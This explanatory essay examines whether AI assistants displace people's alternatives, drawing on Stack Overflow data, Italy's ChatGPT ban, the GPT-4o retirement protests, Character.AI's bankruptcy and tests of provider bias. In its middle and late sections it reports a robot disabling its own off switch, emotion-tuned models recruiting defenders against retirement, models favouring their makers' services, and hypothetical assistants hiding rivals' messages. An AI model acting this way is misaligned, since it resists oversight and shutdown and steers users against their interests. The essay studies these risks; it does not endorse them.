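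Ibrahim and Zaki then repeated the calculation for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, when its effect must have been zero. In communities devoted to idle curiosity, where people ask for simple explanations or the name of a half-remembered film, posts fell by 18 per cent relative to the hobby communities after the launch. They found that those communities had already been shrinking at the same rate for at least five years, so the fall is not good evidence that people were taking their questions to a chatbot.

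Counting bookkeepers before and after assistants arrive could mislead in the same way, but this doesn't explain Stack Overflow's decline. The fastest decline that Ibrahim and Zaki found at any of the earlier dates was about 25 per cent a year, also among the curiosity communities. At that rate, Stack Overflow's questions would have fallen by about two-thirds between ChatGPT's launch and September 2026, but they fell by more than 99 per cent.

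Six months is a short time, and few people used ChatGPT at first. By 2024 and 2025, posts in the advice communities had risen by 24 per cent relative to the hobby ones. But Google had signed a licensing deal with Reddit and begun putting AI summaries above its search results, and either change could have affected the number of visitors. Ibrahim and Zaki therefore don't attribute the rise to ChatGPT, though they think it is hard to reconcile with a large hidden fall.

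Steady totals could also hide AI-written posts and replies replacing human ones. Ibrahim and Zaki used software that estimates how machine-like a text is, and found that the share of AI-written posts had grown by 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones. On their central estimates, this is too little to hide the 8 per cent fall reported in an earlier study of Reddit. They found no comparable increase among replies, but this result is weaker because neither of their two detectors could reliably recognise replies written by two of the four AI models they tested.

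Human advice therefore seems to have held up on many subjects that a free chatbot could also discuss. One possible reason is that a programmer can check an answer by running the code, while someone in a dispute with a landlord can't test the advice before acting on it. People may also want to hear from someone who has been through the same thing. Neither explanation has been tested here, and the totals don't track individuals, so some people may have stopped asking strangers for help while others took their place.

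### Whether a lost alternative could come back

Stack Overflow's archive and its community of people willing to answer questions have different prospects. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes the company's senior vice-president of community, who objects that predictions of the site's demise confuse a change in how people reach knowledge with the loss of that knowledge. This is a fair defence of the archive, which PPC Land puts at roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers, under licences that let others copy them. If every assistant stopped tomorrow, programmers could still look up old problems there.

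Evidence conflicts on whether the people who could answer a programmer's new problem are still in online communities. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a University of Auckland study in which Kenny Ching followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months. Contributors with the highest reputation scores, which reflect other users' ratings of their contributions, withdrew at an accelerating rate. But *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites earlier research in which newer users left and experienced ones stayed.

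Both could be right about different periods. Beginners may have left first, and experts later, when few questions remained that interested them. In that case, recovery would be harder than the decline. Beginners could return in a day, but they would have no reason to until the experts were back, and the experts would have no reason to return until there were questions to answer. Like the bookkeeper, Stack Overflow needs a minimum level of demand to keep going, but nobody has established what that minimum is or whether 969 questions a month is below it. Question counts alone can't establish this, because they don't show how many questions received a good answer or how many would if ten thousand programmers came back at once.

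Friends may be easier to return to, as they were in the trial by Zhao and colleagues, because people go to them for more than answers. The piano teacher's friend would probably still pick up the phone, but her bookkeeper might not be available. A usage record could show that she consulted both of them less, but not whether she could still go back to them.

The loss of public answers could eventually weaken the assistants too. Han and colleagues note that early language models drew heavily on Stack Overflow and its sister sites, and that OpenAI signed a partnership with Stack Overflow in 2024. Programmers now produce little such material about new tools, and Cornelißen considers it an open question whether models can compensate by learning from documentation and code. If they can't, programmers would have a worse assistant for new problems and fewer people to ask when it failed.

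Cornelißen suspects that the same thing is happening inside companies. Someone who solved an odd problem used to record it in the team's shared notes, often with a link to the discussion on Stack Overflow. Now five colleagues may each ask their own assistant the same question and get slightly different answers, without seeing one another's. Cornelißen offers no measurements of this, but suggests writing down any solution that took more than five minutes to find as a simple precaution.

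## Cases of withdrawn assistants and blocked rivals

Since 2023, one government and several companies have withdrawn AI assistants from users, and many server failures have cut off access. The users had no say in this, and they included those who relied on the assistants most. Their responses show whether they could still manage by other means. Like the experiments, these cases are evidence about dependence, but not about the effects of an empowerment reward.

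### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, saying that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models. The ban lasted until late April. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, looked for the ban's effects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared Italian users with Austrian and French ones, about 8,000 people in all.

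Among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, the daily chance of releasing a new version of some software fell by about half, from roughly 2.4 per cent, over the first two working days of the ban, then recovered. The claim that the ban halved programmers' output comes from this drop. But three broader measures of activity showed no clear change in this group, and none of the four measures changed clearly among programmers who listed no organisation. With only one clear result in eight comparisons, the drop could be due to chance.

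Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which follows more than 36,000 users and adds Spain to the comparison. It compares the four working days after the ban with four working days in the week before.

| On a given day | Average | Change in Italy after the ban | Statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any output, all users | 23.1% | +0.6 points | No |
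| Any output, newer accounts | 23.4% | +1.9 points | Borderline |
| Any output, older accounts | 22.9% | −0.8 points | No |
| Closing a reported problem, all users | 1.4% | −0.45 points | Yes |

Across all users, any fall in output was at most about 4 per cent, allowing for the margin of error. But the ban slowed one routine task, closing reported problems, by almost a third.

People with newer accounts, whom the study treats as less experienced, seem to have got slightly more done without ChatGPT, and other programmers accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing them down. They cite a study by Kabir and colleagues in which ChatGPT got 52 per cent of 517 programming questions wrong and people missed the errors 39 per cent of the time. ChatGPT may also have distracted them. The gain was largest in the first two working days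 and then shrank, perhaps because people were finding ways to use ChatGPT again.

Many people in Italy were certainly trying to get around the block. The 2023 paper estimates that Italian searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale of search interest on the first working day, and by an average of 21 points over the week. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals where its users are, rose by about a tenth. A programmer who kept using ChatGPT through a VPN is therefore counted as having coped without it. Many employers forbid such tools, which reduces this miscounting but doesn't eliminate it. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that also uses OpenAI's technology, stayed available throughout.

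When Italy banned ChatGPT, Italian developers complained online that they had lost an essential part of their daily routine, but their total output hardly changed. ChatGPT was only four months old, so few people could have lost a skill by relying on it, and few colleagues would have stopped being available for questions. The ban shows that one early assistant had not become indispensable to programmers, which is to be expected if dependence takes years to develop.

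### Outages and refusals in 2026

Assistants now do much more of programmers' work, so the same ban would probably disrupt it more today. Outages could show how much, but nobody appears to have measured how any outage in 2026 affected people's output. The 90% figure in NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"* comes from a startup founder's remark about a failure on February 24, not from any measurement. Users filed more than 4,700 error reports that day.

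Counts of outage reports don't show whether the people who complained then did the job another way. They also rise both when a service fails more often and when more people use it. According to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, the monitoring site Downdetector received almost no reports about Claude in early 2025 and 314,996 in the first quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the typical daily number of reports about ChatGPT fell from 2,157 to 1,166.

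A second assistant, the obvious fallback, may fail at the same time as the first. *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok down for several users globally* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that all three services had problems at once on September 3, 2026, and that some people also had trouble with Gemini. Someone who used both ChatGPT and Claude could have lost access to both, so the piano teacher's paper diary would have been more useful to her that day than a second subscription.

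The best sign that programmers' dependence on AI has grown comes from METR (2026), a research group that had been measuring how much AI speeds up software developers. It reported in February that significantly more developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which put some people off. Refusing $50 an hour shows that working without an assistant has become unpleasant or expensive, but not that these developers couldn't do it, which METR can't test if they don't take part.

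### The model that users wanted back

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o twice. On August 7, 2025, after 451 days as ChatGPT's default model, GPT-4o was replaced by GPT-5 and removed from the menu. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. Business and education customers could use it inside customised versions of ChatGPT until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

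OpenAI said it restored GPT-4o in August because some subscribers had said they needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming, and that they preferred the model's warmth. By January, it said, only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This may not show that nearly everyone had found a substitute, because the percentage appears to be based on all users, including free users, who couldn't choose the model. With about 900 million people using ChatGPT each week, 0.1 per cent could still be several hundred thousand people.

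Two studies examined what the protesters wrote. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected 1,482 English posts from the nine days around the first removal of GPT-4o. About 13 per cent described depending on the model for work, 27 per cent described an attachment to it, and 6 per cent described both. One person said the sudden loss was a heavy blow to their creative business. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people may exaggerate in public to get a company's attention.

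Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the hashtag for eight months and used a language model to sort 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. Of the posts clear enough to classify, 2.3 per cent were mainly about alternatives, such as moving to another service. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 28 per cent said that nothing else was equivalent, and 11 per cent mentioned personalised help or a history of working together.

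These figures describe people who were still campaigning. Someone who had switched contentedly to GPT-5 or Gemini had no reason to post under #keep4o, so the 2.3 per cent doesn't measure the share of all users who looked for a replacement. Posting peaked around the final retirement in February and then declined. Those who stopped may have found a substitute or given up.

It is also unclear what they had lost. Users called GPT-4o's successors cold and robotic, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of successive GPT models, disputes that the newer models were less empathetic. If its finding is right, some users missed GPT-4o's familiar manner more than its kindness, and a newer model could match GPT-4o on every test of empathy without replacing it for them.

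The same paper reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. The robot in Heitzig and Potham's analysis of the pause button avoids being stopped in a different way, by disabling its own off switch because people would lose too much if it stopped. GPT-4o's users argued for keeping it, and succeeded the first time, without the model disabling anything. Nothing suggests that OpenAI trained the model to recruit defenders, but a company that keeps whichever version people like best may end up with one that they will defend.

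### A companion service in bankruptcy

Character.AI lets people talk to millions of artificial characters, most of them made by other users. De Freitas and colleagues found that it was among the apps that put emotional pressure on users who said goodbye. The company entered bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. According to *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the service would stay up while the company looked for a buyer but would close if no suitable bid arrived, and users could export their data in the meantime.

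*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the investment firm Octave Advisors is behind the bid. A court will consider the sale on December 7 and 8, and Character.ai expects to complete it around December 31. Adult users would keep their accounts, characters and chat histories.

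So far, people have faced the threat of losing the service without losing it. The outcome is different for teenagers, because the accounts and data of users under 18 will not go to the buyer. Character.AI had already ended open-ended chat for them on November 25, 2025, although *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) notes that users could get around its limits by giving a false age and that, anecdotally, young people still did. According to Dupré, 42 state attorneys general tried to block the sale over children's privacy. They say Character.AI holds chats from more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million that belong to minors.

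Privacy and continuity conflict here. Keeping a fifteen-year-old's confessions from an unknown buyer is sensible, but it also means that the
characters' later replies can't draw on them. An export made before the sale would let the user keep the text without giving it to anyone else. For other kinds of support, the October announcement linked to a page of resources.

The planning models discussed earlier, in which an assistant allows for its own failure, treat failure as a technical event with a known rate. But Character.AI's servers worked, and it had many users, who were often devoted. The company cited legal, regulatory and operational difficulties for the withdrawal, which an assistant could hardly predict from its uptime record.

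### What users say they can't move

Some users have tried to carry a companion from one service to another. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 17,053 short extracts from 3,930 Reddit posts about companion chatbots. A language model picked out posts that seemed to come from teenagers, but nobody checked the writers' ages. The researchers published paraphrases to protect the writers' privacy. Because they searched for words connected with attachment and overuse, the posts can show what such users experience but not how common it is.

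One person copied old conversations into a new account to continue with the same characters. Another said that they could rebuild a character on a different service but that it wouldn't be the companion they had known. A third wanted the familiar wording, emojis and excited punctuation back after a change. The conversation log and the character's description are text that anyone can copy. The manner of speaking comes from the company's model, which a user of a hosted service can't take elsewhere, and it can change even if the user stays. One user described a character as dead after an update, though the account still existed.

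Others described losing access to the service, or the prospect of losing it. One had a panic attack when they woke to find the site down, one kept paying because losing access felt unbearable, and one found waiting so intolerable that they used an AI coding tool to build a replacement. Namvarpour and colleagues conclude that the right to export data may not be enough to let people leave. That seems correct for companions, and it limits what data portability can do about lock-in more generally.

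Earlier closures had similar effects. Lai describes research by Banks on the shutdown of the companion app Soulmate. Users who thought of their companion as portable tried to recreate it elsewhere, while those who thought of it as part of the app mourned its loss as a death. So how replaceable a companion is depends partly on what its user believes it is.

### Work recovers faster, as far as anyone can tell

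Programmers got around Italy's ChatGPT ban within days, and their overall output stayed about the same. Six months after GPT-4o was first removed, some of its users were still saying that nothing could replace it. People probably take longer to replace a relationship than a tool, and may never replace it. Code from another assistant is just as useful if it runs, but users have no shared history with a new companion, even one that performs just as well.

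The two kinds of evidence exaggerate the difference, however. GitHub activity measures programmers' work, not whether they miss ChatGPT. A protest hashtag shows that people miss GPT-4o, but some of them may be managing without it. The Italian developers would have looked dependent too if judged by their complaints. No study has followed the same people after a withdrawal and measured both how they felt and what they could do. GPT-4o also fits both categories, since some people had built their work around its behavior and would have had to learn how its successor behaved.

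The trial by Zhao and colleagues suggests that people may be able to resume human relationships more quickly than they can replace artificial ones, but its participants still had friends to turn to. A teenager who had let friendships lapse over two years with an AI companion would have fewer friends to turn to.

### Companies that keep other assistants out

These withdrawals were not attempts to get rid of a competitor. In other disputes, a company has restricted rival assistants, which is closer to market foreclosure. Executives and lawyers made the decisions, and there is no sign that an assistant was involved.

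Meta, which owns WhatsApp, offers its own assistant inside the app. In October 2025 it changed WhatsApp's business terms to ban companies from offering general-purpose chatbots there if those were their main product, starting January 15, 2026. A shop could still use AI to answer its own customers. Meta said the chatbots strained a system built for a different purpose. OpenAI and Microsoft announced that ChatGPT and Copilot would leave WhatsApp. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation, and Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms while it completed its own investigation.

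The exclusion removed ChatGPT from the place where many people already spent their day, though they could still open it in its own app. The search experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggests that this can matter even when the alternative is one tap away.

In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose AI agent can buy things for its user. Amazon alleged that the agent entered customers' accounts without Amazon's permission and disguised itself as a person browsing. Perplexity replied that a customer's agent has the customer's permission, and that Amazon wanted people to keep seeing its advertisements. Amazon has a real interest in knowing which visitors are machines, particularly when they handle payment details, but it also has a shopping assistant. If every large shop admitted only its own assistant, a person's general assistant could do much less for them, and they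 would need a separate one for each shop.

In September 2025, by contrast, US judge Amit Mehta barred Google from making exclusive distribution deals for its search engine, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app, after finding that the company had unlawfully maintained its monopoly in search. The judge included Gemini, which was not part of the violation, so that Google couldn't use the same kind of contract to win the market for assistants. Google can still pay to be the default, which the search experiment suggests is a considerable advantage.

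These cases make the outcome of the suspected failure more plausible, but they do not support the idea that an assistant's training would cause it. Companies promoting their own assistants sometimes make rival assistants harder to reach, and they can decide to do so without a reward function being involved. An assistant trained to keep its user's business could do something similar on a small scale, such as declining to share a calendar with another company's agent, but no such case is known.

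### Tools that make leaving easier

Some of the same companies have made it easier to switch. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The New AI Chatbot Battleground* describes two tools Google introduced in 2026 for bringing a user's history from another chatbot into Gemini. One gives the user a prompt to paste into the old chatbot, which replies with a summary of what it has stored about them, such as their preferences and relationships. The user then gives that summary to Gemini. The other tool accepts a compressed file of past conversations, which Gemini can search. Anthropic introduced a memory-import tool for Claude the same year.

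A weakness of the first method is that the assistant the user is leaving writes the summary. If it left out the pupils' payment arrangements, the teacher might not notice for months. There is no evidence that any chatbot deliberately omits such details, and the uploaded conversations provide a check, but a careful user would still export the full history first and compare the summary with it.

Both methods transfer text, but not the old model's manner, which was what many of GPT-4o's users wanted, or the teacher's sense of which answers she needs to check. A summary also doesn't reconnect the new assistant to her bank and calendar. The text may be most of what matters to someone who mainly wants a competent assistant that knows the names of thirty pupils, but someone attached to a companion could already copy the text and would still lose the companion's manner.

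Google has a clear motive for offering these tools. When they appeared, ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users and Gemini had 750 million monthly users, and the company in second place gains most when switching is easy. The tools also don't help people who want to leave Gemini. They may still benefit users, because each company that makes it easier for its rivals' customers to switch weakens those rivals' lock-in. Nobody has published figures on how many people use the tools or whether they stay.

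Downloadable models solve a problem that importing can't, because someone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, can keep running that exact version after its maker loses interest or goes bankrupt. Ordinary access to GPT-4o offered no such guarantee. When Wu wrote, programmers could still rent a version dated November 2024 from OpenAI, but the company had not preserved the later one that ChatGPT's users knew. The largest downloadable models need expensive hardware, or a rented server that could itself disappear, and the owner has to keep the model working. The piano teacher probably couldn't manage this alone, so she would depend on whoever set it up for her, although she could hire someone else to do it.

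## How displacement could be detected

Detecting displacement requires measuring a person's power with and without the assistant at least twice, once soon after adoption and again later. The gap may have widened because the assistant has become more useful, which raises the person's power with it, or because the person has lost something they used to have, which lowers their power without it. The study of Italy's ChatGPT ban compared programmers with themselves a week earlier, when they already had the assistant, so it couldn't show whether they had lost any ability since adopting it.

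Suppose the piano teacher initially has 4 bits of power with her assistant and 3 without it. The table uses invented figures to show four ways the next year could go.

| Power with it | Power without it | What happened | After a year | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Holds or rises | The assistant learns to chase late payments, and the bookkeeper still comes | 5 and 3 bits | 2 |
| Rises | Falls | The assistant takes over the accounts, and the bookkeeper closes | 5 and 1 bits | 4 |
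| Holds or falls | Holds or rises | The assistant teaches her to do her own tax return | 4 and 4 bits | 0 |
| Holds or falls | Falls | The bookkeeper closes, and then the assistant gets worse | 3 and 1 bits | 2 |

A gap of 2 bits can follow either a good year or the worst of the four, so anyone who tracks only the gap can't tell them apart. The warning sign is a fall in the power users have without the assistant. That fall may have another cause, so the figures still need to be compared with those from a group that doesn't have the assistant.

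Nobody can measure a real person's week in bits, but a list of twenty ordinary tasks, such as moving a lesson or finding out who owes money, could serve as a rough substitute. The teacher's score would be the number she completed to an agreed standard in a fixed time, by any method, including phoning the bookkeeper. Yang and colleagues point out that a measure of reachable states would show no loss if a result stayed possible but other agents controlled whether it happened. For example, the teacher's accounts can still reach the tax office, but perhaps only if the assistant sends them.

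### Taking the assistant away

A withdrawal test directly measures what users can do without the assistant. It needs a task that is safe to fail, a fixed period, and a measurement from before users adopted the assistant.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) shows why the early measurement matters. Some participants worked on fraction problems with an AI, which the researchers then took away. On the last three problems, these people solved 57 per cent and skipped 20 per cent, both worse than the control group. But the researchers had excluded anyone who couldn't do basic fractions, and people in the AI group could pass that check by submitting the AI's answers. The AI group may therefore have kept the kind of weak participants that the check removed from the control group. A few unaided problems at the start would have let the researchers apply the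 same standard to both groups.

The two-week trial by Zhao and colleagues is a useful practical model for a withdrawal test. One group went without AI for two weeks. The control group did so for one day, to make the trial's purpose harder to guess and keep dropout similar between the groups. Among those who finished, 81 per cent of the two-week group and 92 per cent of the one-day group had fully complied. Two weeks afterwards, the two-week group reported lower AI use than the control group, but account records showed no clear difference. The two-week group also reported feeling more competent, but the researchers did not test whether they were. A withdrawal test should therefore record what people do as well as what they report.

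The length of the test affects what it measures. If the assistant is unavailable for a day, the teacher will probably leave the invoices until the next day, but over a month she has to find another way to do them. Suppose she could do 17 of the 20 tasks before she had an assistant, and can do only 8 in the first week without it. If she is back to 16 by the third week, she was out of practice, but if she is still at 8, she lacks something that practice doesn't restore.

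Nobody should test dependence by switching off a diabetic's dosing reminders. For tasks like that, a person can rehearse the fallback while the assistant keeps running, or work on a copy of the records. Some alternatives can be checked without withdrawing the assistant. For example, the teacher can find out whether the bookkeeper is still available by calling to ask for a price and a starting date.

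### Counting routes and finding substitutes

Usage records are cheaper to collect than withdrawal tests. One simple summary borrows the index that economists use for market concentration, which squares each firm's share and adds up the results. Applied to a person's control channels, shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent give

0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30

while shares of 85, 5, 5 and 5 per cent give 0.73. A person with only one channel scores 1.

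A rise from 0.30 to 0.73 shows that the teacher has moved her business to one channel, but doesn't measure what she would lose if that channel closed. Suppose a colleague also scores 0.73 but keeps the accounts in a common format and tried a rival assistant last month. The colleague could switch in a day, while the teacher would need sixty days to find a bookkeeper and rebuild her records. If each loses four hours of work for every day without a replacement, the colleague would lose 4 hours in total and the teacher 240.

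The index also depends on what counts as a separate channel. If the three largest channels in the first example all run on one company's model, they will fail together. Counting them as one channel gives shares of 90 and 10 per cent and raises the index from 0.30 to 0.82.

Financial regulators face the same two problems with banks. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, lists concentration and substitutability as separate vulnerabilities in a report on monitoring the use of AI in finance (FSB, 2025). It also stresses that the supply of generative AI has several layers, so a bank's immediate supplier may depend on another. EU rules (EUR-Lex) require financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers. If a supplier belongs to the same corporate group as the firm, the register must also list the outside subcontractors that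 supplier relies on.

A firm can easily claim that an alternative exists, so supervisors compare the claim with other entries. RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms*, on the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, includes among its warning signs a replacement supplier whose contract is not close to being signed and whose start-up time is longer than the notice period. The teacher could apply the same check to her assistant. If its maker can close the service with thirty days' notice and a replacement takes sixty days to set up, she would have no assistant for thirty days.

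Merger analysis offers a way to measure substitution itself. When two shops want to merge, a competition authority asks how many of one shop's customers would go to the other if their usual shop weren't there. The diversion ratio from A to B is

diversion ratio = use that B gains when A disappears ÷ use that A loses

Suppose the teacher's AI assistant handles 100 jobs a month and then disappears. A rival assistant picks up 50 of them, the teacher does 20 herself, the bookkeeper takes 5 and nobody does the other 25. The diversion ratios, which are the shares of jobs that go to each alternative, are 0.50, 0.20 and 0.05. If the bookkeeper's ratio was 0.30 a year ago, the teacher has mostly lost that alternative, even though she never used the bookkeeper while the assistant was working and her usage shares didn't change.

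The ratios measure only where jobs go, so a second figure should measure how well they are done. If the rival gets 90 per cent of its 50 jobs right, she gets 80 per cent of her 20 right and the bookkeeper gets all 5 right, the total is 45 + 16 + 5 = 66 jobs done correctly. If the total with the assistant was, say, 95, her dependence on it is the difference, 29 jobs a month.

*Product removal*, a marketing study, calculates diversion ratios from shops' total sales after a product is permanently removed from sale, so it needs no records of individual customers. Researchers could do the same when a company retires a model or closes an integration, if they can see sales or traffic for the alternatives. Tasks that users take to a friend instead would be harder to detect.

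When no service has disappeared, researchers can ask people what they would do if one did. *Good practice in the design and presentation of customer survey evidence*, from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), ties the question to the person's last purchase and has researchers first ask whether they would have bought anything at all. Only people who say yes then name a substitute, preferably without seeing a list. In one case the CMA asked shoppers to imagine that the shop had closed for several months, which stops people from answering that they would come back tomorrow. Researchers might ask the teacher what she would have done about her last invoices if the assistant had been unavailable for three months. She could answer "left them" or "asked my bookkeeper", whereas Zou's survey allowed only other AI assistants as answers.

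Two more of the authority's techniques suit assistants well. If a customer names another product from the same company, the interviewer can ask what they would do if all that company's products were unavailable. This would identify a teacher whose backup for the assistant is a calendar made by the same company. The authority also asks some people about a small price rise and others, or everyone, about complete removal. It is mainly interested in customers who are close to leaving, and has to assume that the rest would choose similar substitutes. A study of dependence most needs answers from people who would stay through any price rise, so complete removal is the better question.

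*Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) asked Italians which digital tools chatbots had already replaced for them, rather than asking them to predict what would happen. For writing aids, 24 per cent reported partial replacement and 20 per cent complete replacement. For web search, the figures were 34 and 5 per cent. These percentages probably exclude people who had noticed no change, since only 35 per cent of all chatbot users reported a definite one. The survey can detect displacement of software, but it didn't ask about bookkeepers or friends, or whether people could still use the old tools.

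Asking people about their feelings is less informative, because distress and dependence don't always go together. The young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) associated dependence with constant use, delegation and fading abilities, and one described feeling slightly distressed when chatbots were unavailable.

### Testing what the assistant does

These measures can show that alternatives have gone, but only tests of the assistant's behavior can show whether it helped remove them. The simplest test is to send it two requests that are identical except that the providers' names are swapped. If the assistant prefers its maker's invoicing tool under both descriptions, its choice depends on the name.

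A model's measured preference for itself can depend on where it is tested. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked models to match names with good and bad words. GPT-4o favoured its own name over Gemini's in 98 per cent of its choices on ChatGPT's public website, but in only 53 per cent, close to chance, through the interface for programmers, where it apparently could not identify itself. The figure there rose to 94 per cent when the researchers told the model that it was ChatGPT, and fell to 0.2 per cent when they told it that it was Gemini.

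The preference carried over to advice. When GPT-4o was given the identity of ChatGPT, it rated a proposed security product 5.74 on a seven-point scale if the product ran on GPT and 5.62 if it ran on Gemini. When it was given the identity of Gemini, the ratings were 5.60 and 5.88. The differences were small, but telling the models to be neutral hardly reduced them. A tester who uses the bare model could therefore miss a bias that every customer encounters.

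Other tests have found no bias towards an assistant's own work. In *Structured but Fragile* (2026), four chatbots scored plans for defending computer networks, and the researchers relabelled some plans so that a chatbot appeared to be judging its own work. The relabelling changed the scores by an average of 0.0 across 108 comparisons. This average could hide opposite biases in different chatbots, but it is a reason not to assume that every assistant favours its own name in every task.

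An assistant may favour its maker's product partly because the product is famous. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave three models sets of ten skincare products, one from a real brand and nine from invented brands. When the specifications were identical, the models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. When an invented brand was slightly better, they usually chose it instead. They were evenly split when its rating was about 0.075 stars higher or its price about 7 per cent lower. Persuasive wording also affected the choice, and citing made-up clinical evidence helped an invented brand as much as an extra 0.17 stars. Testers should therefore describe rival tools in the same plain words.

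A tester could offer a rival to the invoicing tool sold by the assistant's maker, increase the discount gradually, and note when the assistant starts recommending the rival. Nobody seems to have tested assistants this way on their own makers' products. Suppose the assistant switches at a 15 per cent discount, while assistants from unconnected companies switch at 7 per cent for the same pair of tools. The 7 per cent reflects the fame or familiarity of the maker's tool, and the other 8 points are what the assistant's connection with the maker costs the user.

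Unconnected models are also the basis of the best existing test. In Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, the programming tasks all need an outside service, such as file storage or translation, that several companies offer. The measure is

bias = share of the model's choices that go to its own company − share of unconnected models' choices that go to that company

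Six of the ten connected models showed a clear bias when they wrote a single piece of code. The largest bias was 18.8 percentage points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it rose to 39.2 points when that model worked as an agent and built a program of ten files. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose Google's services less often than the unconnected models did in single answers, but 16.3 points more often as an agent, so testing only single answers would not have detected its bias.

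Catal and colleagues also measured whether an early choice of company carries over into later files whose tasks don't require it. After Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google in the first file, it chose Google 90 per cent of the time in later ones. Four of the five models they could compare stuck with their own company 30 to 47 points more than unconnected models that had started with the same company. A program spread across one company's services is harder to move, so this test detects lock-in as it builds. Catal and colleagues say that none of this is evidence of intent, and they didn't measure how much money or work leaving would take.

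Biased advice displaces other providers only if people follow it. *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) uses browsing records to compare the brands that an assistant named with similar brands that it left out of the same answer. The user's interest in the product is the same for both, so the comparison removes much of the effect of that interest. Visits rose only for the named brands, and a recommendation had two to three times the effect of a passing mention. Researchers could use the same comparison to test whether bookkeepers lose clients when an assistant doesn't mention them.

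Exports and integrations are easier to check. The tester enters 200 invented invoices, exports them, opens the file in another company's software and counts what is missing. Repeating this after every update would show whether leaving is getting harder. If a broken connection to the maker's own calendar is fixed within a day but one to a rival's calendar takes two months, the delay is worth investigating, though the rival may have caused it.

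A test of how well an assistant refers users to human helpers should measure both the referrals it misses and the ones it makes unnecessarily. Suppose accountants review 100 questions from small businesses and judge that 40 call for a human bookkeeper. An assistant that refers 30 of those 40 misses a quarter of the needed referrals. If it also refers 12 of the other 60, it sends a fifth of those users to pay for help they don't need. If the test reported only missed referrals, an assistant that referred everyone would get a perfect score. The test should also continue after the first reply. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) examines how 17 chatbots respond after a user with suicidal thoughts declines a suggestion to seek therapy. In a bookkeeping version, the user would say she would rather not pay for a bookkeeper, and the tester would check whether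 the assistant mentions the risk again when the tax question gets harder.

### Telling removal from neglect

An assistant that never forwards messages from a user's bookkeeper may be hiding them, or it may have no instruction to forward them. Its logs can help distinguish the two if they record how it affected the user's other tools and helpers as well as what it did for the user. Useful entries would include messages it moved out of sight, file formats it changed and requests from other software that it refused. A change that took effort, made a rival harder to use and did nothing for the user would suggest that the assistant was actively displacing the rival.

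A clear case of displacement doesn't show that the training reward caused it. To test this, the developer would have to train versions with and without the reward and compare them on identical work. Suppose the version without the reward hides 4 per cent of a bookkeeper's messages and the version with it hides 9 per cent. The reward then accounts for 5 percentage points, and the other 4 come from something else, perhaps a clumsy filter for unimportant mail. Detecting this difference reliably takes about 380 messages for each version. It also takes several training runs, because one run can pick up a habit that another doesn't.

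The developer could then vary the weight on the reward. If hiding rises steadily with the weight, it is unlikely to be due to chance. Outsiders can't run this comparison unless the developer gives them both versions, so for products already on sale they would usually have to settle for logs and behavioural tests.

### False alarms and good behaviour for the examiner

Some people who rely heavily on an assistant have lost nothing. A man who can barely use his hands might run his home, post and bank account by voice through one assistant. His concentration index is close to 1 and his gap is large, but if he had 1 bit of power before the assistant came and would have 1 bit without it now, the whole gap is gain. A rule requiring his assistant to make him do more for himself would harm him. He still depends on it, and needs a tested backup more than the teacher does. If the council cut his carer's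 hours because he was managing so well, his power without the assistant would fall and part of the gap would be loss, even though the assistant had done nothing to the carer.

Deference can raise a false alarm. Sharma and colleagues note that adults sometimes choose to let someone else decide, and that this needn't be a problem in itself. A trend can also mislead if the group being measured changes. In feedback that Claude's users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025, the share of conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment rose, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but different people may have started sending feedback. Following the same users over time would rule out that explanation.

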